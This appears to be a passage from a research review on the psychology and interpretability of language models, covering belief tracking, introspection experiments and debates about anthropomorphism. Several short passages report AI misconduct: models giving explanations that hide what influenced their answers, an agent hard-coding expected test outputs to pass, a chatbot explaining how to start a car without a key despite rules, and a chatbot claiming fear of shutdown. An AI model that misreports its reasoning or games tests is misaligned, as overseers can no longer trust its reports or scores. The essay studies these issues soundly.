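These results make it hard to argue that models can only repeat the endings of familiar stories. They are weaker evidence that GPT-5 is better than people at inferring what others think. The models had the last ten rounds in their prompt and no time limit, while people had to remember earlier rounds and choose within three or four seconds. The best formula also fitted GPT-5's play in the inspection game imperfectly. In simulations, the formula switched between working and shirking in 43 percent of rounds, while GPT-5 switched in 53 percent. The researchers ran the models through online services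 and analysed only their choices, so the study provides no direct evidence of how the models made them.

### How Llama looks up a belief

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of two versions of Llama 3 and one of Qwen2.5. They wrote stories that allow precise causal tests. A simplified example is "Bob fills a bottle with beer. Then Carla fills a cup with coffee." Neither container is transparent, and neither character sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains.

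Prakash and colleagues found that the models mark each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are each marked "first", and Carla, the cup and coffee are each marked "second". The models then use these marks to find the answer:

1. While reading the story, the model copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the position of "coffee", which also holds coffee's own mark. This binds the three together.
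2. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their marks to the last position in the prompt. Attention heads find the earlier position with matching marks and bring back the mark for "second drink".
3. The model uses "second drink" to search again, finds "coffee" and brings back the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call each search a lookback. It works like a pointer in a computer program, which stores the location of some data rather than the data itself. An induction head also finds an earlier position by matching, but in a lookback the model copies the same mark to both the place it will search from and the place it needs to find.

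The researchers tested this account with activation patching. They used a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the right answer is "tea", the first drink. They then copied activations at the last position from the run on this second story into the run on the original. The table shows layers of the Llama model with 70 billion weights.

| Layers patched | Answer to the original story after patching | What the copied activations contained |
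|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | beer | The mark for "first drink" |
| After 56 | tea | The word itself |

The answer "beer" is informative because it is wrong for both stories. The model would have answered "tea" if the activations had contained that word, and would have kept answering "coffee" if they had contained nothing relevant. The account based on marks predicts "beer", the first drink in the original story. The effect was consistent across 80 pairs of stories.

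In another test, the researchers changed the marks without changing the words. They ran the original story with its two sentences in reverse order, so that Carla and coffee came first, then copied the activations for "beer" and "coffee" from that run to the same words in the original. "Beer" now carried the marks for the second character and object, so the model answered "beer" when asked about Carla. Copying the activations worked best in layers 33 to 38.

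Some stories also included a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", which means Bob should know about the coffee. The model creates another mark for this relation and uses a third lookback to give Bob access to what Carla knows. Patching the activations for this sentence in layers 10 to 23 could change an answer from "unknown" to the drink. In layers 24 to 31, the researchers had to patch both this sentence and the question, because by then the model had put a copy of the mark in each place and the two had to match. It is less certain exactly what the model retrieves in this step, since stories with only two characters can't separate all the possibilities.

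### Is looking up a drink the same as understanding a belief?

The patching tests show that, at least in these stories, the models follow a systematic procedure that doesn't depend on the particular names and drinks. The models' answers alone couldn't show this, because a model that associated Carla with coffee by some superficial pattern could also answer "coffee". But that pattern wouldn't explain an answer of "beer" after the first patch. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM, a separate set of stories about beliefs.

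However, nobody in the simplified story believes anything false. Carla knows what is in the cup and Bob doesn't, whereas Sally wrongly believes that the marble is in the basket. The first two lookbacks would also be enough to answer a question about an event, such as "What did Carla put in the cup?" Prakash and colleagues regard lookbacks as a general tool for using information from a text. The third lookback has more to do with theory of mind, because it changes what a character knows according to what that character can see.

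The researchers analysed only stories that the models answered correctly, and these stories stated who could see whom. In Ullman's story, a model has to infer that Sam can see into the bag because it is transparent. Pi and colleagues' results suggest that models often fail to make this inference, and patching could test this. If a model never creates the mark for seeing, inserting one from a story in which Sam looks into the bag should correct its answer. If the mark is already there, the error must come from a later step.

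Trott and colleagues anticipated that researchers who know how a model tracks beliefs would still have to decide whether to call the process belief attribution or a set of general-purpose processes that produces the same answers. Comparing the process with the human one would help, but psychologists disagree about how people track beliefs. According to Hu and colleagues, people may use something like a theory of how beliefs lead to actions, imagine what they would do themselves, or read mental states more directly from what they observe. The lookback account describes the model's process in much more detail than anyone can yet describe the human one.

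## Can a model report what happens inside it?

Prakash and colleagues had to patch activations to find out how Llama tracks beliefs, because the model's own account would have proved little. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described carrying the one when it had added 36 and 59 in a different way. Language models learn from text in which people describe their own thinking, so a model can describe a familiar thought process whether or not anything like it took place.

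A model's explanation can also leave out what influenced its answer. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and co-authors showed models multiple-choice examples where the first option was always correct. The models followed this pattern in their answers but generally gave other reasons. As Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, psychologists have known since the 1970s that people also often make up explanations of their own behaviour. To show that a model can introspect, meaning report accurately on its own internal states, researchers need an independent way to know what those states are.

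### Predicting its own answers

In an earlier approach, from 2024, Binder and co-authors trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model, as an outside observer, to predict the first one's behaviour from the same examples. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which suggests that it could draw on something that the examples did not contain. Singh and colleagues note that the model may simply have simulated its response to the hypothetical situation, without observing its own states.

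*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) reports another objection, from Song and co-authors. They argued that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that a model is most similar to itself. They found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves beyond what this similarity explains. In a separate test that van Duijn and colleagues describe, models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Each model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

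Even a task built from a model's activations may not require introspection. Ji-An and co-authors sorted sentences into two groups according to the activations they produced in a model. After seeing some labelled examples, the model labelled new sentences well. But Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict the labels equally well from the words' embeddings, without any later activations.

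### Adding a concept to the activations

Jack Lindsey, who also led the study of addition in Claude, avoided this problem by changing the activations directly. Anthropic announced the results in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*. The method, concept injection, has three steps:

1. To find a vector for a concept such as bread, record the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average activations for 100 other words.
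2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so in half of the trials. Then ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
3. From just before the question until the end of the answer, add the vector to the residual stream at one layer.

The third step is the same operation that researchers use to steer a model with a persona vector. Lindsey set the injection strength to 1, 2, 4 or 8 and used another model to judge the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought and named the right concept. The claim also had to come no later than the first mention of the concept.

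Lindsey tested nine Claude models, and Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were best at reporting injected thoughts. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best injection layer and strength. None of the nine models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. The 20 percent figure may be slightly too high, because it is the best result from a search over many settings with 50 trials each.

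Success depended strongly on where and how hard Lindsey pushed. The best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model.

| Injection | Typical failure | Example from Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | The model denies detecting anything | None needed |
| Too strong | The concept takes over the answer | For "dust", it described "a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust" |
| In a later layer | The model mentions the concept before reporting a thought | It wrote "my typical amphitheaters", then remarked that this was odd |

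Lindsey also found that Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It reported random vectors in only 9 of 100 trials, even when they were much stronger. When Lindsey asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

### One successful answer

After Lindsey injected the vector for "constellations" into Opus 4.1, the model replied that it detected an injected thought, described a sudden awareness of constellations, and mentioned Orion and the Big Dipper. This answer meets some of Lindsey's four criteria for introspection better than others.

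The answer is accurate about the concept, but the model may have made up the details about Orion and the Big Dipper, and nobody can check them.

A model's report is grounded only if it depends on the state it describes. A model can correctly report that it is a transformer because it learned to do so in training, without examining its internal state. In the injection experiment, the report clearly depends on the internal state, because the model reports detecting no injected thought when nobody injects one.

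The state must also lead to the report internally, without the model inferring the state from its own output. Opus 4.1 claimed to detect a thought before it wrote "constellations", so it could not have inferred the injection from that word. Naming the concept is weaker evidence, because Lindsey was still adding the vector while the model wrote, and such steering makes a model talk about the concept anyway.

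The last criterion requires a metacognitive representation, an internal state that represents another internal state. Suppose researchers stimulate a model to say "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It might write "I am thinking about" and then "love" without representing its own state. Asking whether it has an unusual thought is a harder test, because the impulse to say "love" doesn't by itself lead to "yes". Lindsey acknowledges that passing this test is only indirect evidence of such a representation.

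### Does an injection just make "yes" more likely?

Injecting vectors could disturb a model in a way that makes it answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" The model did not answer "yes" more often.

Small open models failed a similar control. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injections made the answer "yes" more likely by the same amount whether the question was about an injected thought or about the Moon being made of green cheese.

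In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with more demanding controls, using 821 concepts and two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model gave a false alarm, but there were only 30 and 50 trials without an injection, too few to rule out a rate of several percent. Injections barely affected answers to plain factual questions. At many layers, however, the models were as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that they had. At one of the better settings, Qwen reported a feeling of having hands in 29 percent of trials and agreed in 16 percent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, though it said yes more often when asked whether it had received an injection itself. A bias toward saying yes therefore explains the results at some layers but not all, and simple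 factual questions are too weak a control.

Another solution is to avoid yes-or-no questions. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave models ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked which one had changed. The table shows averages over six kinds of label.

| Model | Correct position after an injection | "None" when there was no injection |
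|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4 billion weights) | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing would be correct 10 percent of the time, and a general push towards "yes" wouldn't help a model choose among the ten positions. The scores are higher than they would be for ordinary concepts, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. Still, the scores show that even small models can have usable information about a change in their activations.

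### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

A model can report that a concept was injected and still name the wrong one. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, Qwen3-235B detected between 4 and 54 percent of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14 percent of trials. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". If the model had partial access to the concept, its wrong guesses should have been related concepts, such as "cake" for "bread".

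Lederman and Mahowald also stopped the injection just before the model began its answer. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it named the right concept much less often for injections in the middle or later layers. The correct names in Lindsey's experiment may therefore be due in large part to steering during the answer. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to people noticing that something has changed and then inventing an account of what it was.

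Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, obtained a more favourable result with a smaller Qwen model. They injected a concept only while the model processed an earlier part of the conversation, then had it pick the concept from a numbered list of nine. The model had to answer with a number, so an impulse to say the word could not help it. To measure success, they calculated how much information the answers gave about the injected concept. A perfect score would be

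log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits

and the best of 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits. They read these answers from a layer near the end of the network, because the signal faded before the output. The model almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that the result shows only that traces of the concept persist, not that the model recognises them as an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

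Their results also depended heavily on the prompt. With a plain explanation of the experiment, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to only 0.3 percent. When they added a document arguing that language models can introspect, the probability was 39.9 percent with an injection and 0.8 percent without one. The same document made Llama 3.3 less accurate. A low detection rate is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

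### An injected thought or an odd prompt?

In Lindsey's experiment, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" were true in the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected into its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they often classified these prompts as injections. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama still mostly chose "injection", and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

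Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may detect only that something is odd. They compare this to a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds a threshold. Such a program could be very accurate without representing its own state as a state.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as introspection. Lindsey had already suggested that the models detect anomalies, and Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly in one's own activations can be introspection if the report meets the four criteria. Singh and colleagues concede that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. A person can correctly report feeling dizzy without knowing whether a drug or a boat caused it. Singh and colleagues' experiment is strong evidence against the claim that these models recognise injections as injections, but weaker against the claim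 that they can report an unusual internal state.

### How the answer changes from "no" to "yes"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used transcoders to trace how Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion weights, detects injections. The researchers found features they call gates, which normally support the answer "no". An injection activates many features in earlier layers that suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer "yes". When the researchers reset the gates to their values from runs without an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they copied the suppressed gate values into runs without an injection, the model reported one up to 25 percent of the time.

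They also tested whether some concept vectors happen to point in a "yes" direction. If there were only one such direction, a vector and its opposite could not both trigger detection. But when they subtracted one easily detected concept's vector from another's, the result and its opposite both triggered detection in 23 percent of pairs.

The ability to detect a thought seems to come from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma reported a thought about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, an open model with published checkpoints, the false alarms disappeared only after developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. But post-training may also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, detection rose from 11 to 64 percent and false alarms rose from 0 to 7 percent.

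Zou and colleagues found a similar split among attention heads. One group affects whether the model reports a change, and one or two heads in a later layer help select the position it reports. Redirecting the attention of those later heads to a different word often made the model name that word's position. Macar and colleagues had found no single head that mattered much. The difference may come from the tasks. Zou and colleagues changed one earlier word, and only attention heads can carry information from that word to the end of the prompt.

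Researchers can also train models to report what happens inside them. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a model with 7 billion weights learned to name injected concepts that were absent from its training. Singh and colleagues warn that such training may create a mechanism for the task instead of revealing a general ability.

### Reporting learned preferences

No model encounters injected concepts in ordinary use. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied reports about something a model had learned. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictitious characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, chooses between washing machines by a hidden formula,

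value = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ *x*ᵢ

where *x*ᵢ is the machine's score on an attribute such as noise or price, and *p*ᵢ is how much Gregor cares about it. The researchers drew the values of *p*ᵢ at random, so common sense could not supply them, and training showed the model only the correct choices. In separate conversations, they asked it to state the values.

The model learned to choose well before it could describe its choices. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated with the hidden values at 0.82, but its descriptions correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to describe anything. Smaller Qwen models never reached this stage when the researchers trained all their layers.

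Atkinson and colleagues then looked for grounding inside the network. They gave copies of the model from both stages a little extra training on new characters, and measured which parts of the added weights mattered for choosing and which for describing. The overlap, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.34 in copies that described their choices accurately and 0.08 in copies that did not. Measuring this overlap could become a way to check reports that nobody can verify from behaviour. The evidence so far is limited because the accurate copies all came from the later stage and the inaccurate ones all came from the earlier stage, so the difference in overlap might reflect some other effect of longer training.

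### Reports of emotion

Reports of emotions are harder to test because researchers have no hidden formula to compare them with. Schulz and Scheuber discuss a 2025 study in which GPT-4 answered a questionnaire about anxiety. Its score was low at first, rose into the range for high anxiety after a story about an event such as a car accident, and fell partway back after a relaxation text. But GPT-4 could have produced these scores by extrapolating from text about how people feel after accidents and relaxation exercises.

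Finding a representation of an emotion in the activations would not show that the model has that emotion. "Sadness" was one of Lindsey's 50 concepts, and its vector came from the prompt "Tell me about sadness", so it represents a subject the model is about to discuss. A model that correctly reports this vector has shown some access to the representation, but not that it is sad. Opus 4.1 claimed to have emotional responses to some other injections, but Lindsey notes that the experiment cannot show whether anything in the model corresponds to these claims.

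Schulz and Scheuber think better evidence would come from states caused by what happens to a machine, such as repeated tool failures, with no text that names the emotion. Researchers could then look inside the model for a representation that affects both its behaviour and its reports. Among studies that describe language models in psychiatric terms, Schulz and Scheuber found none that produced a state in this way.

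Even a grounded report of fear would not show whether the model feels anything. Lindsey distinguishes access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and report, from phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. Lindsey thinks the experiments are arguably evidence for a form of access consciousness but do not directly address phenomenal consciousness. Some philosophers hold that experience requires a mental state that represents another mental state, so for them it would matter whether models meet Lindsey's fourth criterion. Others think consciousness depends on biology, in which case even perfect introspection would not make a language model conscious.

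## Human-like or alien: the assumptions compared

Researchers mostly agree about what Opus 4.1 wrote in the introspection experiments, but they disagree about whether "introspection", a word people use for their own minds, also fits a language model. "Belief", "reasoning" and "personality" raise the same problem, and researchers' answers depend partly on what kind of thing they think a language model is.

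### When a psychological term is worth using

One practical answer is that a psychological term fits if it helps to explain and predict what a model does. In the 2024 version of *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff and co-authors defend this view with the distinction between thin and thick descriptions, which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle and made famous. Ryle imagined two boys who each quickly close one eye. A thin description gives only the movement, which is the same for both boys. A thick description adds that one has a twitch and the other is winking at a friend.

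Hagendorff and co-authors call a description of a language model thin if it covers only the model's internal representations. A thick description also uses terms such as "intuition" or "creativity" to explain patterns in what the model writes, even if nobody has found anything corresponding to them in its activations. They point out that people describe one another this way too. Saying that someone believes it will rain explains why they took an umbrella, although nobody can point to the neurons that make up the belief. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes attributing plausible mental states to a model as one strategy for deciding practical matters, such as when to trust it.

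Hagendorff and co-authors acknowledge that the underlying mechanisms differ between people and machines, and that many psychological terms carry value judgements that can mislead the public about what a machine can do.

If we judge terms by their usefulness, some will fail. "Keeps track of what Sean has seen" helped predict GPT-3's answers, but Han and colleagues found that "agreeable" did little to predict how often models would give in to a user. A term can also predict a model's words without explaining them, as "anxiety" may for a model that has read many descriptions of anxious people.

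### Alien minds and complex systems

Some of the writers who practise "LLM psychology" on the alignment forums agree that models have complex cognition, but regard it as fundamentally alien even though it comes from human text. Animals build concepts from raw sensations, whereas a language model starts with language, in which people have already formed many of the concepts. These writers therefore look to the study of animals for methods, and they want fieldwork as well as experiments. Jane Goodall, for example, lived near chimpanzees and watched them, and so discovered that they use tools.

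Researchers do fieldwork on a model by talking with it at length and looking for surprises, which they can then investigate in ways that are impossible with animals. Suppose a chatbot that should refuse illegal requests explains how to start a car without a key. A researcher can return to the same point in the conversation and change one detail at a time, such as how remote the user's location is or how frightened the user sounds. Each attempt starts afresh because the model, unlike a chimpanzee, doesn't remember the earlier ones.

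Experiments also have to suit their subject. The primatologist Frans de Waal describes how scientists once thought humans were uniquely good at recognising faces, because they had tested other primates mostly on human faces. Other primates turned out to be excellent at recognising faces of their own species. Experiments on a language model should likewise start from what it learned to do, which is to predict text, as McCoy and colleagues did with ciphers.

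The comparison with animals helps less with fieldwork than with experiments. Goodall could affect the chimpanzees she watched, but a chatbot's next sentence depends directly on everything the user has written. Someone who expects an alien mind may write prompts that lead a model to describe itself as one.

Other researchers want to find out what models do before taking up the question of minds. In *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) imagine that a laboratory releases the "Newformer", a model that outperforms every transformer but has no attention heads and is too expensive to train again. Much of what researchers know about transformer internals would be useless for studying it. They could still ask whether it repeats phrases too often, or how many examples it needs to learn a task.

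This has already happened on a smaller scale. Methods for visualising the memory of an LSTM do not work on transformers, but tests of subject-verb agreement do. Holtzman and colleagues also say that observing behaviour has guided research on internals. Researchers noticed that transformers copy names from earlier in a text, which led them to look for attention heads that copy, and then to induction heads.

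A list of behaviours could go on forever, so Holtzman and colleagues propose a way to judge which ones are worth listing. They treat a behaviour as a rule that predicts some aspect of a model's output from its input. The information that the rule provides is

*I* = *H*(output) − *H*(output | rule)

where *H* measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose a model gets stuck repeating itself in half of its texts. A rule that always predicts from the prompt whether this will happen provides 1 bit, and a rule that predicts no better than a coin toss provides none. But if a model involves no random choices, the most informative rule is a copy of the model itself, which explains nothing. The best rule is therefore the one that minimises

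length of the rule + α *H*(output | rule)

where α sets how much accuracy matters compared with simplicity.

This standard favours neither human-like nor alien descriptions. "Answers according to what the character saw" and "prefers the more common phrase" are both short rules, and researchers can compare how much each predicts. In practice, nobody can calculate these quantities for all the text a large model might produce, so the formula is more useful as a statement of the goal than as a procedure.

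### One mind or many characters

All of these approaches can treat a model as a single subject. Murray Shanahan and co-authors argued in 2023 that it is better to think of a chatbot as playing a character. If a chatbot says it is afraid of being switched off, researchers should first explain why the model produced a character who says so. Others add that the user helps create the character, because the user and the model each try to predict the other. On this view, the character's mind belongs to the conversation rather than to the model, though it may be useful to talk as if the character had beliefs.

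Trott asks whether comparing a model with an individual person is a category error. A model has learned from far more text, by far more people, than anyone could read in a lifetime, so a better comparison may be a chorus, a society, or language itself. Trott was influenced by research on distributed cognition, which studies how people and their instruments can think together, as pilots and dials do in a cockpit. The personality test results fit the idea of characters well, since the scores depended so much on the prompt.

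Press reports in 2026 offered evidence that the mechanisms inside a model are not unified. According to The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, compares a model that contradicts itself to a book that calls pizza the best food on one page and pasta on another; nobody would ask what such a book really thinks. Jeffrey's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* describes the banana finding differently, saying that the model uses different mechanisms for "bananas are yellow" and "bananas are red".

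The reports seem to refer to an experiment in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). The paper extends attribution graphs to show why an attention head attends to one position and not another, by splitting the head's score into contributions from pairs of features. In the experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and to the same question with "red".

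The researchers expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated colour, but found no clear evidence that it did. One group of attention heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour fitted, and another group did so when it didn't. In the "yellow" prompt, the researchers weakened a feature for yellow and strengthened one for red. The first group then attended less to "banana", the second attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, apparently without the model computing the sum first.

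Jeffrey's version is closer to this experiment, but the experiment does not support the claim that the mechanisms are unconnected. Both groups of heads respond to the same features for bananas and colours, in opposite ways, and both affect the same answer. Kamath and colleagues do conclude that models have distinct mechanisms for computing an answer and for checking one, but they compare this to a person who sees that 24 × 4 can't be 1,023,331 without working out the product. If people also have separate ways to produce and check an answer, having both is not evidence that a model lacks a unified mind.

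A better test would look for contradictions. Researchers could strengthen the feature for red at "banana" and see whether the model changes its answers to both "What colour is a banana?" and the yes-or-no question. If only one answer changed, the two answers would depend on separate information, as The Decoder's version implies.

### Two opposite errors

Anthropomorphism is attributing human qualities to something without good reason. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms are common in work on language models and becoming more so. They consider these terms often useful, but warn that the assumptions behind them can narrow research. Two examples are the assumptions that models have to reason in ordinary language and that researchers should evaluate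 them on tests written for people.

Adrian de Wynter of Microsoft reviewed hundreds of computer science papers. According to IBM's *A Microsoft researcher sent some goats on a mission* (2026), 57 percent of them assumed from the start that language models have human-like traits. Of the papers that set out to study such traits, 77 percent concluded that they exist. The second figure is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because some of those conclusions may be right. The sample also includes only papers that de Wynter reviewed, so it may not represent the field.

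Researchers usually introduce anthropomorphism into an experiment when they choose a test or leave out a control. If they give a model a personality questionnaire, for example, they assume that agreeing with an item means the same for a model as for a person. A control such as the factor analysis by Peereboom and colleagues can catch this mistake.

Anthropocentrism, the opposite error, is judging a model by human standards without good reason. Millière and Rathkopf think AI researchers have neglected it because they are trying so hard to avoid anthropomorphism. In one form, which the two call auxiliary oversight, researchers conclude that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test, when something else about the test caused the failure.

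They cite an experiment in which people did better than models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models saw only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

Other obstacles lie in the model. Researchers can choose how many times one experimental model repeats its internal processing before it answers. The model had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars "because the ___ were too big". It preferred "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. Nanda and co-authors found a different obstacle in their small network for modular addition. The network had already developed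 a general procedure, but memorised answers interfered with it until further training removed them.

The danger is that researchers could excuse any failure this way. For example, models that solved letter-sequence puzzles did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics took this as a sign that the models couldn't reason by analogy, while defenders replied that the new version required counting, which models do badly. Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether the failure comes from the parts of the system that produce its successes. If it comes from other parts, it doesn't count against the ability.

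This rule is clear for counting but less clear for the transparent bag of popcorn. Whether davinci-003's failure there counts against its theory of mind depends on whether that ability includes working out what someone can see, which no measurement can settle.

Correcting one error can lead to the other. Examples in the prompt make a test fairer if people had practice, but a model can also learn a trick from them, as davinci-003 seems to have done on the puzzles about machines and widgets. Researchers who give examples therefore need test items on which the trick fails.

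Mechanistic chauvinism, another form of anthropocentrism, is the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it succeeds in a different way from people. Millière and Rathkopf argue that competence depends on whether the method is general. A model with a general procedure for addition would be competent, however strange the procedure looked to a person, but one that had only memorised a table of sums would not, because it could not handle new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku is an intermediate case, since it seems to use memorised sums of last digits as part of a method that works on many problems.

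One might object that human thought has to be the standard because it is the only undisputed example of thinking with language. Millière and Rathkopf accept human thought as a starting point. Researchers can look for something like human memory or reasoning in a model, then revise these categories as they learn how the model works. They may eventually need new categories that don't apply to people.

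### Three levels of comparison

A distinction that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982 clarifies much of this dispute. Marr separated the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. For example, if the problem is to find the sum of two numbers, one procedure is to add column by column and carry the one. A person can follow that procedure with a pencil, and a pocket calculator can do it with electronic circuits.

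De Wynter's criticism of anthropomorphism concerns the physical level. In the computer game *Age of Empires II*, de Wynter built simple logic gates, the building blocks of all digital computers, including those that run language models. A goat on grass stands for 0 and a goat on a bridge stands for 1. Saying that the goats cooperate or have intentions sounds absurd, which is a good reason to be careful with such words. But "intention" would sound just as out of place in a description of single brain cells. What a system's parts are like doesn't determine what procedure they carry out together.

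Millière and Rathkopf want to compare people and models by the procedures they use. If the definition of an ability included the physical parts that carry it out, a computer could never have any human ability, and no experiment would be relevant.

The table applies the distinction to the cases. It leaves out the physical level, where brains and computer chips always differ.

| Case | Did the model's answers match people's? | Was its procedure like people's? |
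|---|---|---|
| Grammar in BERT | Researchers mostly compared BERT with linguists' descriptions, which it partly matched | Unknown |
| "John" and "Mary" in GPT-2 small | Usually, but an extra "Mary" caused strange errors | Probably not |
| 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Unlike the school method |
| Negation in BERT and later models | BERT's answers were closer to people's first reactions than to their considered ones | Probably not in later models |
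| Shift ciphers in GPT-4 | Nobody tested people | Probably not, since success depended on how common the shift was |
| Slot machines in GPT-3 | It scored slightly better than people | No, because it did not explore as people do |
| Personality questionnaires | Some average scores did, but usually not the pattern of answers | No good evidence that it was |
| False beliefs | Mostly, on standard stories | Unknown |
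| Injected concepts in Claude | People can't take this test | Unknown |

Addition is the clearest example of matching answers from a different procedure. With the slot machines, GPT-3's good overall score concealed the difference.

Several of the unknowns are as much about people as about models. For example, psychologists disagree about how people track beliefs. Whether Claude's addition is human-like also depends on which human method it is compared with. Estimating a sum mentally and then correcting the last digit is closer to Claude's method than carrying the one is.

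A model and a person may be solving different problems even when they give the same answer. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages, but it had been trained mostly to predict text. Decoding and prediction lead to the same answer when the message is an ordinary sentence, but to different answers when it is an unlikely one. Agreement on ordinary material is therefore weak evidence that a model and a person are solving the same problem, and researchers need cases where the two problems have different answers.

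### Testing behaviour or looking inside

Cherep and colleagues argue that researchers should study AI agents (models that take actions, such as browsing a website or editing code) by systematically observing and disturbing their behaviour. Their main target is the habit of judging agents by a single score. If *M* is the score and φ is some property of the agent's strategy, the score cannot identify the strategy when two agents *A* and *B* have

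*M*(*A*) = *M*(*B*) but φ(*A*) ≠ φ(*B*)

Suppose two agents are asked to fix a faulty program and are scored on whether it then passes a set of tests. One agent fixes the fault, and the other hard-codes the expected answers. Both pass, so a behavioural test has to use something other than this score to distinguish them, such as the changes each agent made to the code.

Cherep and colleagues regard mechanistic interpretability as complementary, but think findings about internals are hard to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold across many situations. Hagendorff and co-authors add practical reasons to study behaviour. Behaviour is what users encounter, some of it appears only in very large models, and researchers can observe it even when a company keeps the weights secret.

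Researchers who study internals can reply that a behavioural test separates two strategies only if they lead to different behaviour in some situation that someone thinks to try. Ordinary questions about Bob and Carla, for example, would not have revealed the marks for "first" and "second" that Prakash and colleagues found by patching. Millière and Rathkopf also think that looking inside a model is the most direct way to find out whether it failed because of something unrelated to the ability being tested.

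But they warn that research on model internals has its own form of anthropomorphism, since a feature can look like a human concept even if the network hardly uses it. Studying internals can rule out more explanations than studying behaviour, but the XOR networks of Méloux and colleagues show that more than one explanation can still remain.

The two kinds of study have done best when each produced something the other could test. Observations of copying led researchers to induction heads, and the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between "John" and "Mary" led them to sentences that the model gets wrong.

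### What each field has to assume

Researchers in the four fields don't have to assume that models are human-like or alien. Each field requires only a weaker assumption, though its researchers often assume more.

| Field | What it needs to assume | What its researchers often assume as well |
|---|---|---|
| Machine psychology | A model's behaviour has patterns that hold across different wordings | Human tests measure the same things in models, and each model is one participant |
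| BERTology | Researchers can tell what a model has encoded from what a probe has learned | The model uses the linguistic categories that a probe can find |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Some behaviours have a causal explanation simpler than the whole network | Only one such explanation is correct, and people's labels for features are accurate |
| LLMology | Some findings about one model also apply to others | The best comparison is with an individual person |

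The extra assumptions are useful as hypotheses. Tenney and colleagues would probably not have looked for a pipeline in BERT without the linguists' categories. Trott and colleagues used a test of human theory of mind to measure how much GPT-3 had learned from language. Researchers go wrong when they treat an assumption as a result, for example by reporting a personality score without checking whether the model has the trait.

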